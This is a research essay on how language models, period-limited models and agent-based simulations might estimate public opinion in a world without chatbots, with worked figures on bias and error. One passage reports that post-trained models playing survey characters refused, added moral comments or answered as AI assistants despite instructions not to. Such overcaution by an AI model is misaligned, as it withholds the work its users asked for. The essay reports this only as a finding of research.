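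The likely reason is that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When the researchers stated the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and otherwise refused. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price. A prompt about a world without chatbots has the same problem because it mentions chatbots. People who had never heard of chatbots would not be thinking about their absence when asked about basic income.

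Background details can also bring chatbots' influence into the simulated world, just as a person's party or ideology can. If chatbots had put people out of work, for example, the real unemployment rate for 2026 would reflect those job losses. But if the prompt leaves the rate out, the model has to estimate it. The safest details to include are events that chatbots could hardly have influenced, such as the pandemic and the inflation of 2022.

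Gui and Toubia recommend a different solution, which is to tell the model what the experiment is. Their improved prompt explained that the price was random and asked for a prediction of what a customer would do. This reduced the error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For a world without chatbots, a researcher might write:

> Imagine two versions of the United States that were identical until November 2022. Companies then released generative chatbots in one version but not the other. Events that did not depend on chatbots happened in both as they did in reality. For each version, predict the percentage of adults who would support a basic income in 2026.

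This prompt is better than the one about the nurse because it makes clear which question the researcher is asking. A more capable model isn't enough to fix an ambiguous prompt, which can stand for two questions with different correct answers. But a model can still answer a clear question wrongly. With the clearer prompt, GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large, and part of that gain may have come from asking the model to predict customers instead of playing one. Further training on real people's answers from the same survey brought the error down to 11 points, but no such answers exist for a world without chatbots.

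### Attitudes that come from post-training

Even if an instruction made a model leave out everything connected with chatbots and nothing else, its simulated people might still have some of a chatbot's attitudes. Post-training changes how a model plays any character, whatever date the character is from.

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six models. They gave each model characters who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group of people, and asked for each character's opinion of the group. A third of the characters disliked the group. About a third of the base models' answers included something negative, compared with only 9% of the post-trained models' answers. The post-trained models were also more likely to refuse, to add a moral comment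 or to answer as an AI assistant, even when the prompt told them not to.

In a second experiment, the models played 1,322 real survey respondents and gave four words to describe each American party's supporters. The post-trained models used more positive and less extreme words than the base models. Real people and base models both used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats, and post-training greatly reduced this difference. A company might reasonably want an assistant to be this even-handed, but reducing the difference makes the simulated public less like the real one.

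Post-training improved the models in some ways. They followed instructions better and were closer to real people in how often they described a party by the social groups that support it. But they were too positive, and they used extreme words too rarely, which put them further from real people than the base models on that measure. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always the better choice.

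The bias from post-training would cancel out if it were the same in both simulated worlds, but the experiments give some reason to doubt this. The two kinds of model differed most when the character disliked someone, and the size of the difference also varied by subject. Suppose people without chatbots would be more hostile to basic income. A post-trained model might soften their hostility more than it softened the milder doubts of people with chatbots, and so hide part of the effect of chatbots on opinion.

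A base model would avoid this bias, but it tends to continue a list of instructions instead of following them. The models that respond best to "answer as if AI did not exist" are therefore the ones whose attitudes developers have deliberately changed. A base model trained only on text from before chatbots would not need the instruction.

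## Can a model trained only on text from before AI supply the baseline?

GPT-3, the base model behind the first silicon samples, had a training cutoff of October 2019, so its training text contained nothing about ChatGPT or COVID-19. Researchers could therefore use the pandemic to test whether a model can predict how people would respond to circumstances that its training text never describes, which is close to what the baseline requires.

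### Asking a model from 2019 about the pandemic

*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) examines why American liberals and conservatives came to disagree about the pandemic. Each side's position might have followed from ideas it already held, or party leaders might have been able to steer each side toward either position. Surveys can't easily settle this, because leaders usually start telling people what to think about a new issue before anyone measures opinion. With GPT-3, the researchers could ask about masks and vaccines as if no politician had yet mentioned them.

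Each prompt started with the speaker's politics. The conservative version began "I am a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican", then mentioned a proud vote for Donald Trump and called the Democrats a disaster for the country. The liberal version was the same with the parties reversed and Hillary Clinton in place of Trump. The prompt then introduced the COVID-19 pandemic as one of the biggest political issues and named a controversy, such as whether masks in public places should be optional or mandatory. It ended with an unfinished sentence like "I believe this is a", which GPT-3 completed.

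The researchers covered 49 issues in 179 different wordings. They gave each wording to both kinds of speaker and collected 500 completions every time, or 179,000 in all. To score completions as varied as "terrible idea" and "great plan", they used a program that turns phrases into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings:

score = similarity to "good idea" − similarity to "bad idea"

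The partisan gap is the average liberal score minus the average conservative score. The researchers counted a forecast as correct if this gap had the same direction as the gap in real surveys, which came from a 2021 study by Gadarian and co-authors and from Gallup polls.

GPT-3 got the direction right in 84% of cases, far more often than chance would explain. The liberals it simulated were more willing to wear masks and get vaccinated, and more supportive of mandates and of closing bars and restaurants, while the simulated conservatives more often wanted individuals to decide. There were reasons to expect the opposite, even though this pattern seems obvious now. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of death and aversion to contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

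GPT-3 also got some partisan differences wrong. Its simulated conservatives were more likely than its simulated liberals to support requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants, and to call the virus dangerous. The simulated liberals were more likely to favour keeping schools open, but also more likely to favour closing them. When the researchers asked for reasons, the simulated conservatives who feared the virus often described it as a foreign weapon, while the simulated liberals who did not fear it often expressed trust in scientists and the government.

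Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that a wrong prediction may mark a point where history departed from what earlier political ideas implied. For example, conservatives might have been the cautious ones if leaders had presented the virus as a foreign threat. They also accept that the wrong predictions may simply be model errors. Any estimate of the baseline would have the same problem. If a simulated public without chatbots differs from the real public, the simulation can't show whether AI's influence or the model's error caused the difference.

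### A correct direction and a correct level

Getting the direction right is much easier than getting the percentages right. Suppose 70% of liberals and 50% of conservatives support a mask mandate. A simulation that estimated 95% and 10% would get the direction right, and so would one that estimated 31% and 30%. Neither would be accurate enough to detect the five-point shift in support that AI caused in the basic income example.

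The study's design also limits what it can show about levels of opinion. Every speaker was a strong partisan, so the answers cannot be combined into an average for all Americans. Every prompt also told the model that the issue was politically controversial, which may have encouraged it to produce a disagreement, though it didn't reveal which side would take which position. The earliest real surveys about the virus found relatively little difference between the parties.

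Kozlowski and colleagues first tried similar prompts on 37 questions about established subjects such as abortion and gun control, and most wordings of the prompts gave the right direction on 35 of them. They point out that this doesn't prove the model was equally accurate about a hypothetical virus, because nobody had surveyed Americans about COVID-19 in 2019. The surveys they used for comparison were taken after politicians had begun to shape opinion.

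Kozlowski and colleagues also needed to add only one event to the prompt, which took one sentence. To estimate the baseline, the prompt would have to describe almost everything that has happened since the model's training cutoff, except chatbots.

### Building models from old text

GPT-3's training text happened to end just before the pandemic. In 2024, the psychologist Michael Varnum and co-authors proposed deliberately training models on historical text so that psychologists could question "faux individuals" whose answers might reflect the psychology of past societies, as Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* reports. The reason to train such models is that prompts can't reliably keep a modern model from using what it has learned. Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, a blog post about such models, compares the problem to that of a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938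 and cannot forget the war that followed.

Training an existing model further on old text is cheaper than training a new one from scratch. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) further trained GPT-4o mini on about 200 passages from 1905 to 1914 for $29.50. They showed expert readers a real passage beside answers from three models and asked which was real. The readers chose the real passage 56% of the time, the further-trained model's answer 30% of the time, and the original GPT-4o mini's answer only 4% of the time. The training helped a lot, but the result was still less convincing than real writing. Further training also leaves in place what the model learned from modern text.

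A period-limited model avoids this because its developers train it from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie-1930. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931.

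*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. It is much smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Text from old paper documents is hard to train on because transcribing it by machine introduces errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%. Modern AI transcription makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

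Post-training can also introduce modern influences. To make Talkie conversational, its developers first trained it on examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers, and trained it further on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version spoke in the numbered lists typical of chatbots. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less faithful to its period, and hope to use period-limited models as graders in future.

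Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each answer in their post-training examples to contain only words from a particular historical passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This restriction would keep out the word "chatbot". But modern models still helped write some of the questions and select the examples, so modern preferences could have influenced which old passages became examples of a good answer.

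### Testing for leakage

Developers can test for leakage by measuring how unexpected a model finds descriptions of events from different years. If P is the probability the model assigns to a description, then:

surprise = −log₂(P) / (length of the description in bytes)

A byte is roughly one letter of English text, so if a model gives a five-letter word a probability of 1 in 1,024, the surprise is 10 bits, or about 2 bits per byte. Luo and colleagues used this measure on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For the period-limited models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it remained roughly flat.

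Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain events and give their dates. Under the more generous scoring, Talkie explained 53.3% of the events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of those from after it. One version of TypewriterLM explained 20.3% and 0.6%. The pre-cutoff figure matters too, because a model that can't recall anything will show no leakage.

Information from later years still leaked into the models. TypewriterLM had some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because its training text included later volumes of publications that began before 1913, and the library catalogue dated every volume by the year the series began. Talkie's developers found that it had details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

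Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, faced a more extreme version of the dating problem while building a model of Chinese writing from before 1840. The available collections had no publication dates, so Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection mostly stopped at 1644, nearly two centuries before the cutoff, but also contained twentieth-century material.

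Liu dated the books again, cleaned them and trained a new model, but some later writing remained in the training text. None of the tests on the model revealed it. Compared with modern models, the new model's surprise was about 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, as one would expect from a successful cutoff. Liu found the later writing by searching the training text for signs that the cleaning rules had not used. The search turned up at least four whole books that were apparently too late, and a medical text with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

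The leakage that matters most for public opinion may be even harder to find. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests could miss social values from after the cutoff, because detecting them requires someone to elicit and judge particular answers. A model meant to represent 2022 could fail to identify ChatGPT and still reflect later public attitudes to basic income.

### Plausible answers and probable answers

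Keeping later text out of a model does not ensure that it represents the earlier period well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Many of the questions specify a point of view. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have explained the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The real historian credited Indians, who had founded a college before Macaulay wrote his famous minute on education. A wrong answer, taken from a colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

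The researchers scored models in two ways. In likelihood scoring, a model assigns probabilities to the real answer and to several wrong ones, and is correct if it gives the real one the highest. In free generation, a model writes its own answer, and a modern model judges it against answers from the period. These are scores out of 100:

| Scoring method | Model | Filling in missing text | Writing from a point of view | Facts and reasoning |
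|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood | Same design, trained on the modern web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Free generation | Talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Free generation | GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |

Talkie was the best of the models that could be scored by likelihood. In free generation, it scored far below GPT-5.6, though it beat GPT-4o at writing from a point of view. Scores from the two methods are not comparable because the tasks are different.

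For a simulated opinion poll, likelihood is the more relevant method. A poll measures how common each answer is, and free generation can show only that a model can produce one suitable answer. If 48% of people support basic income, a model that always writes a convincing argument against it will sound realistic every time but put support at 0%. Hindsight could also change the proportion of supporters without making any single answer sound out of place.

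Underwood and colleagues similarly argue that a model with a high likelihood score could help researchers study how common an attitude was at different times. They add that no model has yet scored well enough to support such research reliably. On questions that required writing from a point of view, Talkie's base model rated the real answer as more likely than the alternatives only about a quarter of the time.

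The commercial models err in a different way, by exaggerating the past. They put "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where real novelists of the period would not have, and make female characters too pious. A current model playing an American from 2022 might similarly mention the pandemic in every answer. But commercial models have improved quickly, and Underwood and colleagues think the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can criticise their own anachronisms, not from models trained without modern text. That may well be right for a classroom chatbot, but a model used for the baseline would also have to reproduce how many people held each view.

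### Four requirements, and a cutoff of 2022

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used Talkie to study people living now. They had 240 people predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. The people who had Talkie came away with a lower opinion of how much people valued kindness and honesty a century ago. The researchers set out four requirements for drawing conclusions from experiments like this:

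1. **Historical grounding.** Researchers should report what text the model learned from, what it is supposed to represent, and how its answers compare with evidence from the period.
2. **Temporal integrity.** The cutoff has to hold for the whole system that people use, including its post-training, prompts and safety filters.
3. **Interaction specification.** Researchers should report how they chose the prompts and answers, because those choices can create the result.
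4. **Comparative attribution.** Researchers should measure how the models they compare differ in other ways, such as style and ability, because those differences may explain the result.

Even a model that meets these requirements does not establish what a past population believed, according to Yakura and colleagues. Its output reflects the writing that people published and libraries preserved, which over-represents the educated and well connected. When they compared Talkie's moral judgements with old Gallup polls, the two agreed in direction on five of eight questions, while guessing would match about four. The polls dated from 1936 or later, so some of the disagreement could reflect real changes in opinion.

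A model with a 2022 cutoff would be trained on better evidence. Far more kinds of people write online than wrote books in 1913, although many still post very little. Varnum told Scientific American that researchers might weight historical models' answers to correct for this sort of bias, or compare them with other records. Both would be easier for 2022, when pollsters were asking representative samples about hundreds of subjects.

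Finding enough text would also be easier. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The internet of 2022 has much more text, and nobody has to transcribe it from paper. Researchers have trained families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, mainly to test financial forecasts without hindsight. They used about 100 billion tokens for each year, and the largest models have 4 billion parameters, according to Luo and colleagues. Larger models generally simulate survey answers better, so a useful model with a 2022 cutoff would probably need to be much bigger and cost more to train.

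A web page dated 2019 can include a paragraph that someone added in 2024. Researchers could exclude such later additions by using only copies that a web archive saved before November 2022. Those copies would contain hardly any chatbot-written text, which is the main advantage of a date cutoff over filtering.

To see the difference, suppose that chatbots wrote 40% of a collection of recent pages. Suppose also that a filter removes 90% of those pages and mistakenly removes 5% of the human ones. Out of every 100 pages, 4 chatbot pages and 57 human pages would remain:

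4 / (4 + 57) ≈ 7%

These are invented figures, but they show how a good filter could leave a lot of AI text behind.

Recommender algorithms may already have changed what people wrote before November 2022, and the baseline used here includes any such influence. Removing it would require a cutoff many years earlier, which would make the opinions even more out of date.

A researcher would probably use the base model without post-training, to avoid introducing influences from after the cutoff. If a current assistant graded the model's answers during post-training, as Claude did for Talkie, the model would learn to give answers that chatbots tend to rate highly. The researcher could still give the base model a backstory followed by an unfinished sentence to complete, as Argyle and colleagues did with GPT-3.

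Comparing two models is harder. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of Talkie by training a model of the same design on text from the modern web. A researcher could likewise train one model on text up to November 2022 and another of the same design on text up to 2026, then ask both the basic income question. But the difference between their answers would reflect four years of elections, wars and price rises as well as chatbots, so it would not measure the effect of AI alone.

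### A frozen past and a present without AI

Even with no leakage, a model with a 2022 cutoff gives the opinions of 2022 at best. It may not even do that, because its training text comes from many years. Underwood and colleagues note that training a model only on old text does not guarantee that it will distinguish between periods within that text. When they asked Talkie for writing from particular years, it sounded about 13 years too modern on average. A 2022 model could instead give outdated opinions. On a subject like same-sex marriage, where opinion changed quickly, older arguments in the training text might make its simulated public more conservative than the real public of 2022.

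Even a perfect model, like an old survey, could only show what people thought at the time. If support for basic income was 49% in late 2022, both would give 49%, whereas the earlier example assumes 52% for a 2026 without chatbots.

The model would be more useful for questions that nobody asked in 2022. A researcher could describe a later event in the prompt, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with the pandemic, and ask what people would think about it. But a sentence about rising rents conveys little of how paying them for four years would affect people's opinions.

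A model trained on later text with AI removed might supply the baseline, but AI's influence would be hard to remove because chatbots have affected a great deal of what people write. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens suggest a similar experiment that only requires leaving out a set of novels. To measure how far a group of novelists changed attitudes to marriage, they propose training models with and without the novelists' books and comparing the results.

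Yakura and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with the Second World War. They imagine training a model forward from 1930 to 1950 twice, once on text that includes the war and once on text that does not. Almost everything written in those years refers to the war, so researchers would have to construct the second set instead of filtering it from existing text. They say that neither model would represent a possible history, and that there is no record for checking the version without the war.

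Simulating 2023 to 2026 without chatbots would have the same problem. Deleting every article that mentions AI would remove much of what people wrote about schools, jobs and the stock market in those years, and it wouldn't add what they would have written instead. To get from 49% to 52%, a researcher would have to model how people's opinions would have changed over those four years.

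## Can a simulated society be run forward without AI?

An *agent-based simulation* might cover the four years that a model of 2022 leaves out. In this kind of computer model, many simulated people, or agents, act, communicate and change over time.

Social scientists have built agent-based models since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling used one to study how neighbourhoods become segregated. In the older models, each agent follows simple rules. An agent's opinion might be 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, and when it meets another agent, an equation moves that number a little towards the other agent's opinion. In newer *generative* models, a language model plays each agent, so agents can read a news story and argue about it.

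### One simulated year

Many generative simulations follow the design of *Generative Agents* (2023), in which a language model played the residents of a small virtual town. The residents remembered what happened to them, made plans, formed relationships and organised events. Later systems are much larger. *Debiasing International Attitudes* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OASIS can simulate a million social media users and that AgentSociety covers movement around a city and the spread of misinformation.

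Sukiennik and colleagues simulated how Americans' views of China changed from 2005 to 2025. Each simulated year worked like this:

1. Every agent had a profile. The researchers combined General Social Survey answers with Twitter accounts to make about 2,000 profiles, which included political views and media habits.
2. The agent saw headlines from that year's news about China, picked the ones that suited its interests and received the full articles.
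3. The agent reflected on how the articles fitted with what it already believed, and updated its view.
4. The agent answered a survey about China, and the next year began.

Other simulations add conversation between agents. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet, and the other read it and then stated its own opinion. A separate language model turned that reply into a number from −2 to 2. Both agents then added the exchange to their memories, which became part of their next prompts.

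A simulation of 2022 to 2026 would need news, conversation and events in the agents' own lives. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) points out that most simulations leave out lived experience, and places agents in a simulated economy where their decisions have consequences. Lived experience matters for opinions on basic income, because someone who loses a job may change their mind without hearing any new argument.

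### Two copies of the same society

A researcher could start two identical simulated societies from 2022 survey data, feed both the same outside events, and add chatbots to only one. The difference between the two in 2026 would be an estimate of s, the shift that AI has caused.

As with simulated surveys, an error that is the same in both copies cancels out of the difference. Other errors don't, as these invented figures show:

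| What goes wrong | Support with chatbots | Support without chatbots | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 52% | 5 points |
| Agents drift four points too far towards support in both copies | 61% | 56% | 5 points |
| Agents drift as above, and chatbots also sway them by four points too much | 65% | 56% | 9 points |
| In both copies, support moves 60% of the way to the language model's favoured answer, 67% | 63% | 61% | 2 points |
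| Agents drift four points too far in both copies, but the researcher corrects only the copy with chatbots | 57% | 56% | 1 point |

When a model pulls both copies towards its favoured answer, the copy that starts further away moves more, so the gap between them shrinks. If k is the fraction of the distance that support moves, then:

Apparent shift = (1 − k) × s = 0.4 × 5 = 2

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because real surveys exist only for a world with chatbots. If both copies have the same error, the researcher should leave both uncorrected and subtract the apparent shift between them from the real survey result. That gives the correct baseline of 52% (57 − 5), even though the simulated society without chatbots ended at 56%.

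Experiments suggest that the errors will often differ between the copies. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds, and also surveyed the agents repeatedly without any discussion. Without discussion, all the agents with firm views for or against subsidies stayed on their side in all five models tested. With discussion, GPT-4.1's agents still held their positions, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents did.

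In a group with more mixed views, even the direction of discussion's effect depended on the model. Compared with no discussion, it reduced the spread of opinion by 0.26 (on a scale from −1 to 1) for GPT-4.1, increased it by 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 5 and hardly changed it for Claude Opus 5. The models kept much the same order on a second subject, the four-day week, so the differences between them seem fairly stable.

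A chatbot is one more participant in the discussion. If a model's agents give in too easily in arguments, the error will probably be larger in the copy with chatbots, and the simulation will exaggerate AI's influence.

### What the designer has to decide

The designer has to decide which events would have happened without chatbots. The inflation of 2022 belongs in both copies of the simulated society. The stock market boom that followed ChatGPT is a harder case, as is a close election in which AI was an issue. The designer can use real news articles for the copy with chatbots, but has to remove some and rewrite others for the other copy.

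The designer also has to decide how often agents use chatbots and what they ask. Many people in the experiment by Velez and colleagues never discussed basic income with their chatbots, so a simulation in which every agent did would overstate the effect.

Another choice is who talks to whom. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, simulated 100 social media users with fixed views on regulating AI. Connecting slightly more of the like-minded users at the start raised the share of interaction between users on the same side from 46% to 54%. Showing each user ten posts at a time instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) finds that contact mainly between like-minded agents can keep a population divided, while more contact across groups can speed up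 agreement. Chatbots may change these connections too, because someone who asks a chatbot about basic income might otherwise have asked a relative.

The remaining choice is how far one opinion moves another. A classic rule, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, assumes that people never entirely let go of their original view:

new opinion = g × original opinion + (1 − g) × average opinion of contacts

Here g measures stubbornness, from 0 to 1. If someone starts at 0.2, their friends average 0.7 and g is 0.8, their new opinion is (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.30.

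In a rule-based simulation, the researcher sets g and can see the effect of changing it. In a generative one, stubbornness depends on the language model and the prompt. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) concludes that its agents largely follow the Friedkin–Johnsen pattern. But *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) finds that this holds only for some families of models. In others, a hidden anchor pulls agents towards a view outside the group's initial range of opinions. Agents can also change their opinions too abruptly. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), two political groups moved towards neutrality on nuclear energy more sharply with language-model agents than under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule.

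A designer can limit these problems by giving the language model less to do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models make strategic choices, such as where to invest, while fixed rules determine how the market works. A simulation of public opinion could similarly use a language model to generate conversations and a rule fitted to data on real people to determine how far each conversation changes an opinion.

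### Do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

Chuang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents on 15 subjects with known answers, such as whether global warming is a hoax. The agents began with opinions spread evenly from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so the average was 0. After 100 exchanges, the average was −1.33 for false statements and 0.52 for true ones. The agents drifted towards the truth whatever character they were playing. Even when every agent started convinced that global warming was a hoax, the group ended up rejecting it, with an average of −1.3.

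Agents that answered repeatedly without talking to one another drifted in a similar way, which means that much of the drift came from the model rather than from persuasion. Chuang and colleagues suggest that post-training may be responsible. Telling agents to believe only information that supported their existing views kept opinions more varied, but it also meant that the researcher chose how stubborn the simulated people were.

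This drift could hide a benefit of chatbots. If chatbots have talked many people out of a conspiracy theory, belief in it should stay high in the copy without chatbots. But the simulated people there might abandon it anyway, and the researcher would then conclude that chatbots had made no difference. The question of basic income has no correct answer, so these results don't show which way simulated opinion about it would drift.

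*DEBATE* (2025) compared simulated conversations with real ones, using the recorded opinions and discussions of 2,788 people in groups of four. The simulated versions of these people also agreed with one another too quickly, though further training on human data made their opinion changes more realistic. Simulation was harder when the agents had to produce the whole discussion than when they could build on what real people had said. Agents in the copy without chatbots would face the harder task, because they would have to produce all four years of discussion themselves.

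Some apparent changes of opinion are noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that when real people answered the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers switched sides. With one language model, existing methods of simulating people produced switches in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, even though nothing had happened in between. The paper's own method lowered this to 7.4%, but with another model it produced only 0.4%, making the simulated answers far too stable.

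Few studies have compared simulated opinion with many years of real opinion data. Sukiennik and colleagues did so using Pew's surveys, and their simulated Americans became far more negative about China than real Americans did, even though the models' training text covered most of the period, which should have made the task easier. Stripping the articles they read down to neutral facts helped only modestly. A separate "devil's advocate" agent that criticised the articles before the simulated Americans reflected on them helped most.

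The researchers knew which correction worked best because they had Pew's results. They also exposed agents to counterfactual information, which is closer to what a simulation without AI requires, and got contradictory results from GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3. They suspect each model has biases related to where it was developed.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, however, reports that OpinioNet, a 2026 system, matched real changes of opinion on social media better than Friedkin–Johnsen and two other classic models. OpinioNet simulates communities that respond to outside events, to one another and to their own past opinions. This result is encouraging for the copy with chatbots, but it doesn't show that the system could predict opinion once something as widespread as AI is removed.

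### Are generative simulations any better than the older kind?

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 generative simulations and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Some researchers had a language model judge the realism of its own output. Most studies ran the simulation only once, so nobody could tell whether a second run would have turned out differently.

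Even the objective checks often tested the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how an algorithm changes behaviour on social media, researchers need to check whether simulated people share and respond to posts as real people do. Whether the posts are written like real ones matters little. Models are also trained on published social science, so an echo chamber that forms in a simulation may simply reproduce a pattern described in that research.

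Larooij and Törnberg also argue that generative simulations are harder to interpret than older ones. Schelling's model is a crude picture of a city, but it is simple enough for a reader to trace how its rules produce segregation. Nobody can do that with a language model's billions of weights. *Too Human to Model* (2025) similarly argues that generative agents are too complicated to explain how a society works and not realistic enough to stand in for its members.

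Defenders can point to some progress. Larooij and Törnberg themselves found that about half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that AgentSociety's developers checked it against the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) addresses the complaint about single runs by simulating a real technology forum 30 times, for 30 days each.

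Cost limits small simulations less than large ones. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that in June 2025, a run with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. At those prices, a thousand runs would cost between $5,000 and $100,000. Simulating a whole country would cost far more.

Ye and colleagues think researchers can keep using generative simulations if they test whether small changes in design alter the results. In one experiment, two agents played a game in which each could cooperate or act selfishly. Writing the agents' descriptions as bullet points instead of a paragraph, with the same meaning, cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but changed it by only about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Researchers who test only one model can therefore miss the problem.

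Ye and colleagues agree with the objection that every research method is sensitive to its design, but reply that other fields have developed standard ways to test for this. Another objection is that testing cannot make an agent human, so simulations should only suggest hypotheses. Ye and colleagues accept that simulated evidence may remain weaker than evidence from people, but say a result that holds up across several models and designs deserves more weight than one that does not. That seems right, although models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake. Larooij and Törnberg likewise see a use for generative simulations in exploring ideas early on, which would suit a simulation used as an alarm better than one used to measure AI's influence.

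### How a small error grows over four years

A rule-based model simple enough to work out by hand shows how much depends on the strength of persuasion. Suppose that chatbots directly persuade an extra 1% of the population to support basic income each year. Suppose also that, for every 100 people who have come round because of chatbots, another 15 follow during the next year because those people talk to them. Then:

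shift this year = 1.15 × shift last year + 1

After four years, the shift is 5.0 points. Now suppose the simulated people are 20% too easy to persuade, both by chatbots and by one another. The 1 becomes 1.2 and the 15 becomes 18:

| Year | True shift | Shift when persuasion is 20% too strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The error grows from 0.2 points in the first year to 1.3 points by the fourth. That is more than the 0.8 points that adding 0.2 each year would give, because each person wrongly persuaded goes on to persuade others.

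An error of 20% is optimistic. Park and colleagues found an error of about a factor of five, even with detailed information about each person. If persuasion were five times too strong, the equation would give a shift of 56 points, which is impossible because only 48% of people would be left to persuade in the world without chatbots.

Real surveys would quickly expose an error that large in the copy with chatbots. But people also persuade one another in the copy without chatbots, about rents, elections and everything else that affects their view of basic income. If the simulation makes that influence slightly too strong, the error can grow for four years with no survey to reveal it.

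## How could an estimate of something unobservable be checked?

No survey can confirm an estimate that 52% of people would support basic income in a world without chatbots. But researchers can test the method behind the estimate on questions with known answers, and they can compare parts of the estimate with experiments on real people. Verasight calls synthetic samples "predictions, not measurements of public opinion", and people usually judge forecasters by how accurate their past forecasts were.

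### Predicting surveys that already exist

*Retrodiction* means predicting the result of a past survey without using that result. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee tried this with the General Social Survey. They hid about a tenth of the results at a time (a result is one question in one year), trained their system on the rest and had it predict the hidden percentages. In a harder test, they hid every year's results for some questions.

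When the system had answers from other years, 74% of its predictions came within five points of the real result. Without them, 17.5% did, and 34% came within ten points. Basic income is closer to the first case because pollsters asked about it before 2022.

Estimating a baseline for 2026 also means predicting beyond the last usable survey, which is harder than filling a gap between two surveys. The system's average error was 3.4 points for gaps and 4.9 points for years after the last survey it had. The larger error is about the size of the five-point shift in the basic income example.

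Estimating public opinion in a world without chatbots would be even harder. Kim and Lee's system could use people's other answers from the same year, but no such answers exist for that world.

Leakage can also make a retrodiction look more accurate than it is. A hidden question may have a near-duplicate in the same survey, so Kim and Lee also hid whole groups of related questions. The share of predictions within five points was almost the same, 73%. Their language model processed only the wording of questions, and its training text ended by September 2021, so it was unlikely to have memorised many results from that year. A current chatbot might recall a 2022 result, so a fair test needs a model whose training text ends before the survey.

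Researchers should also compare any elaborate method with a simple one. A trend line through a question's earlier results had an average error of 3.0 points, against 3.8 for Kim and Lee's language model. But a trend line needs at least two earlier results, and 60% of the questions had only one. The language model also did slightly better than the trend line when the nearest survey was at least three years away.

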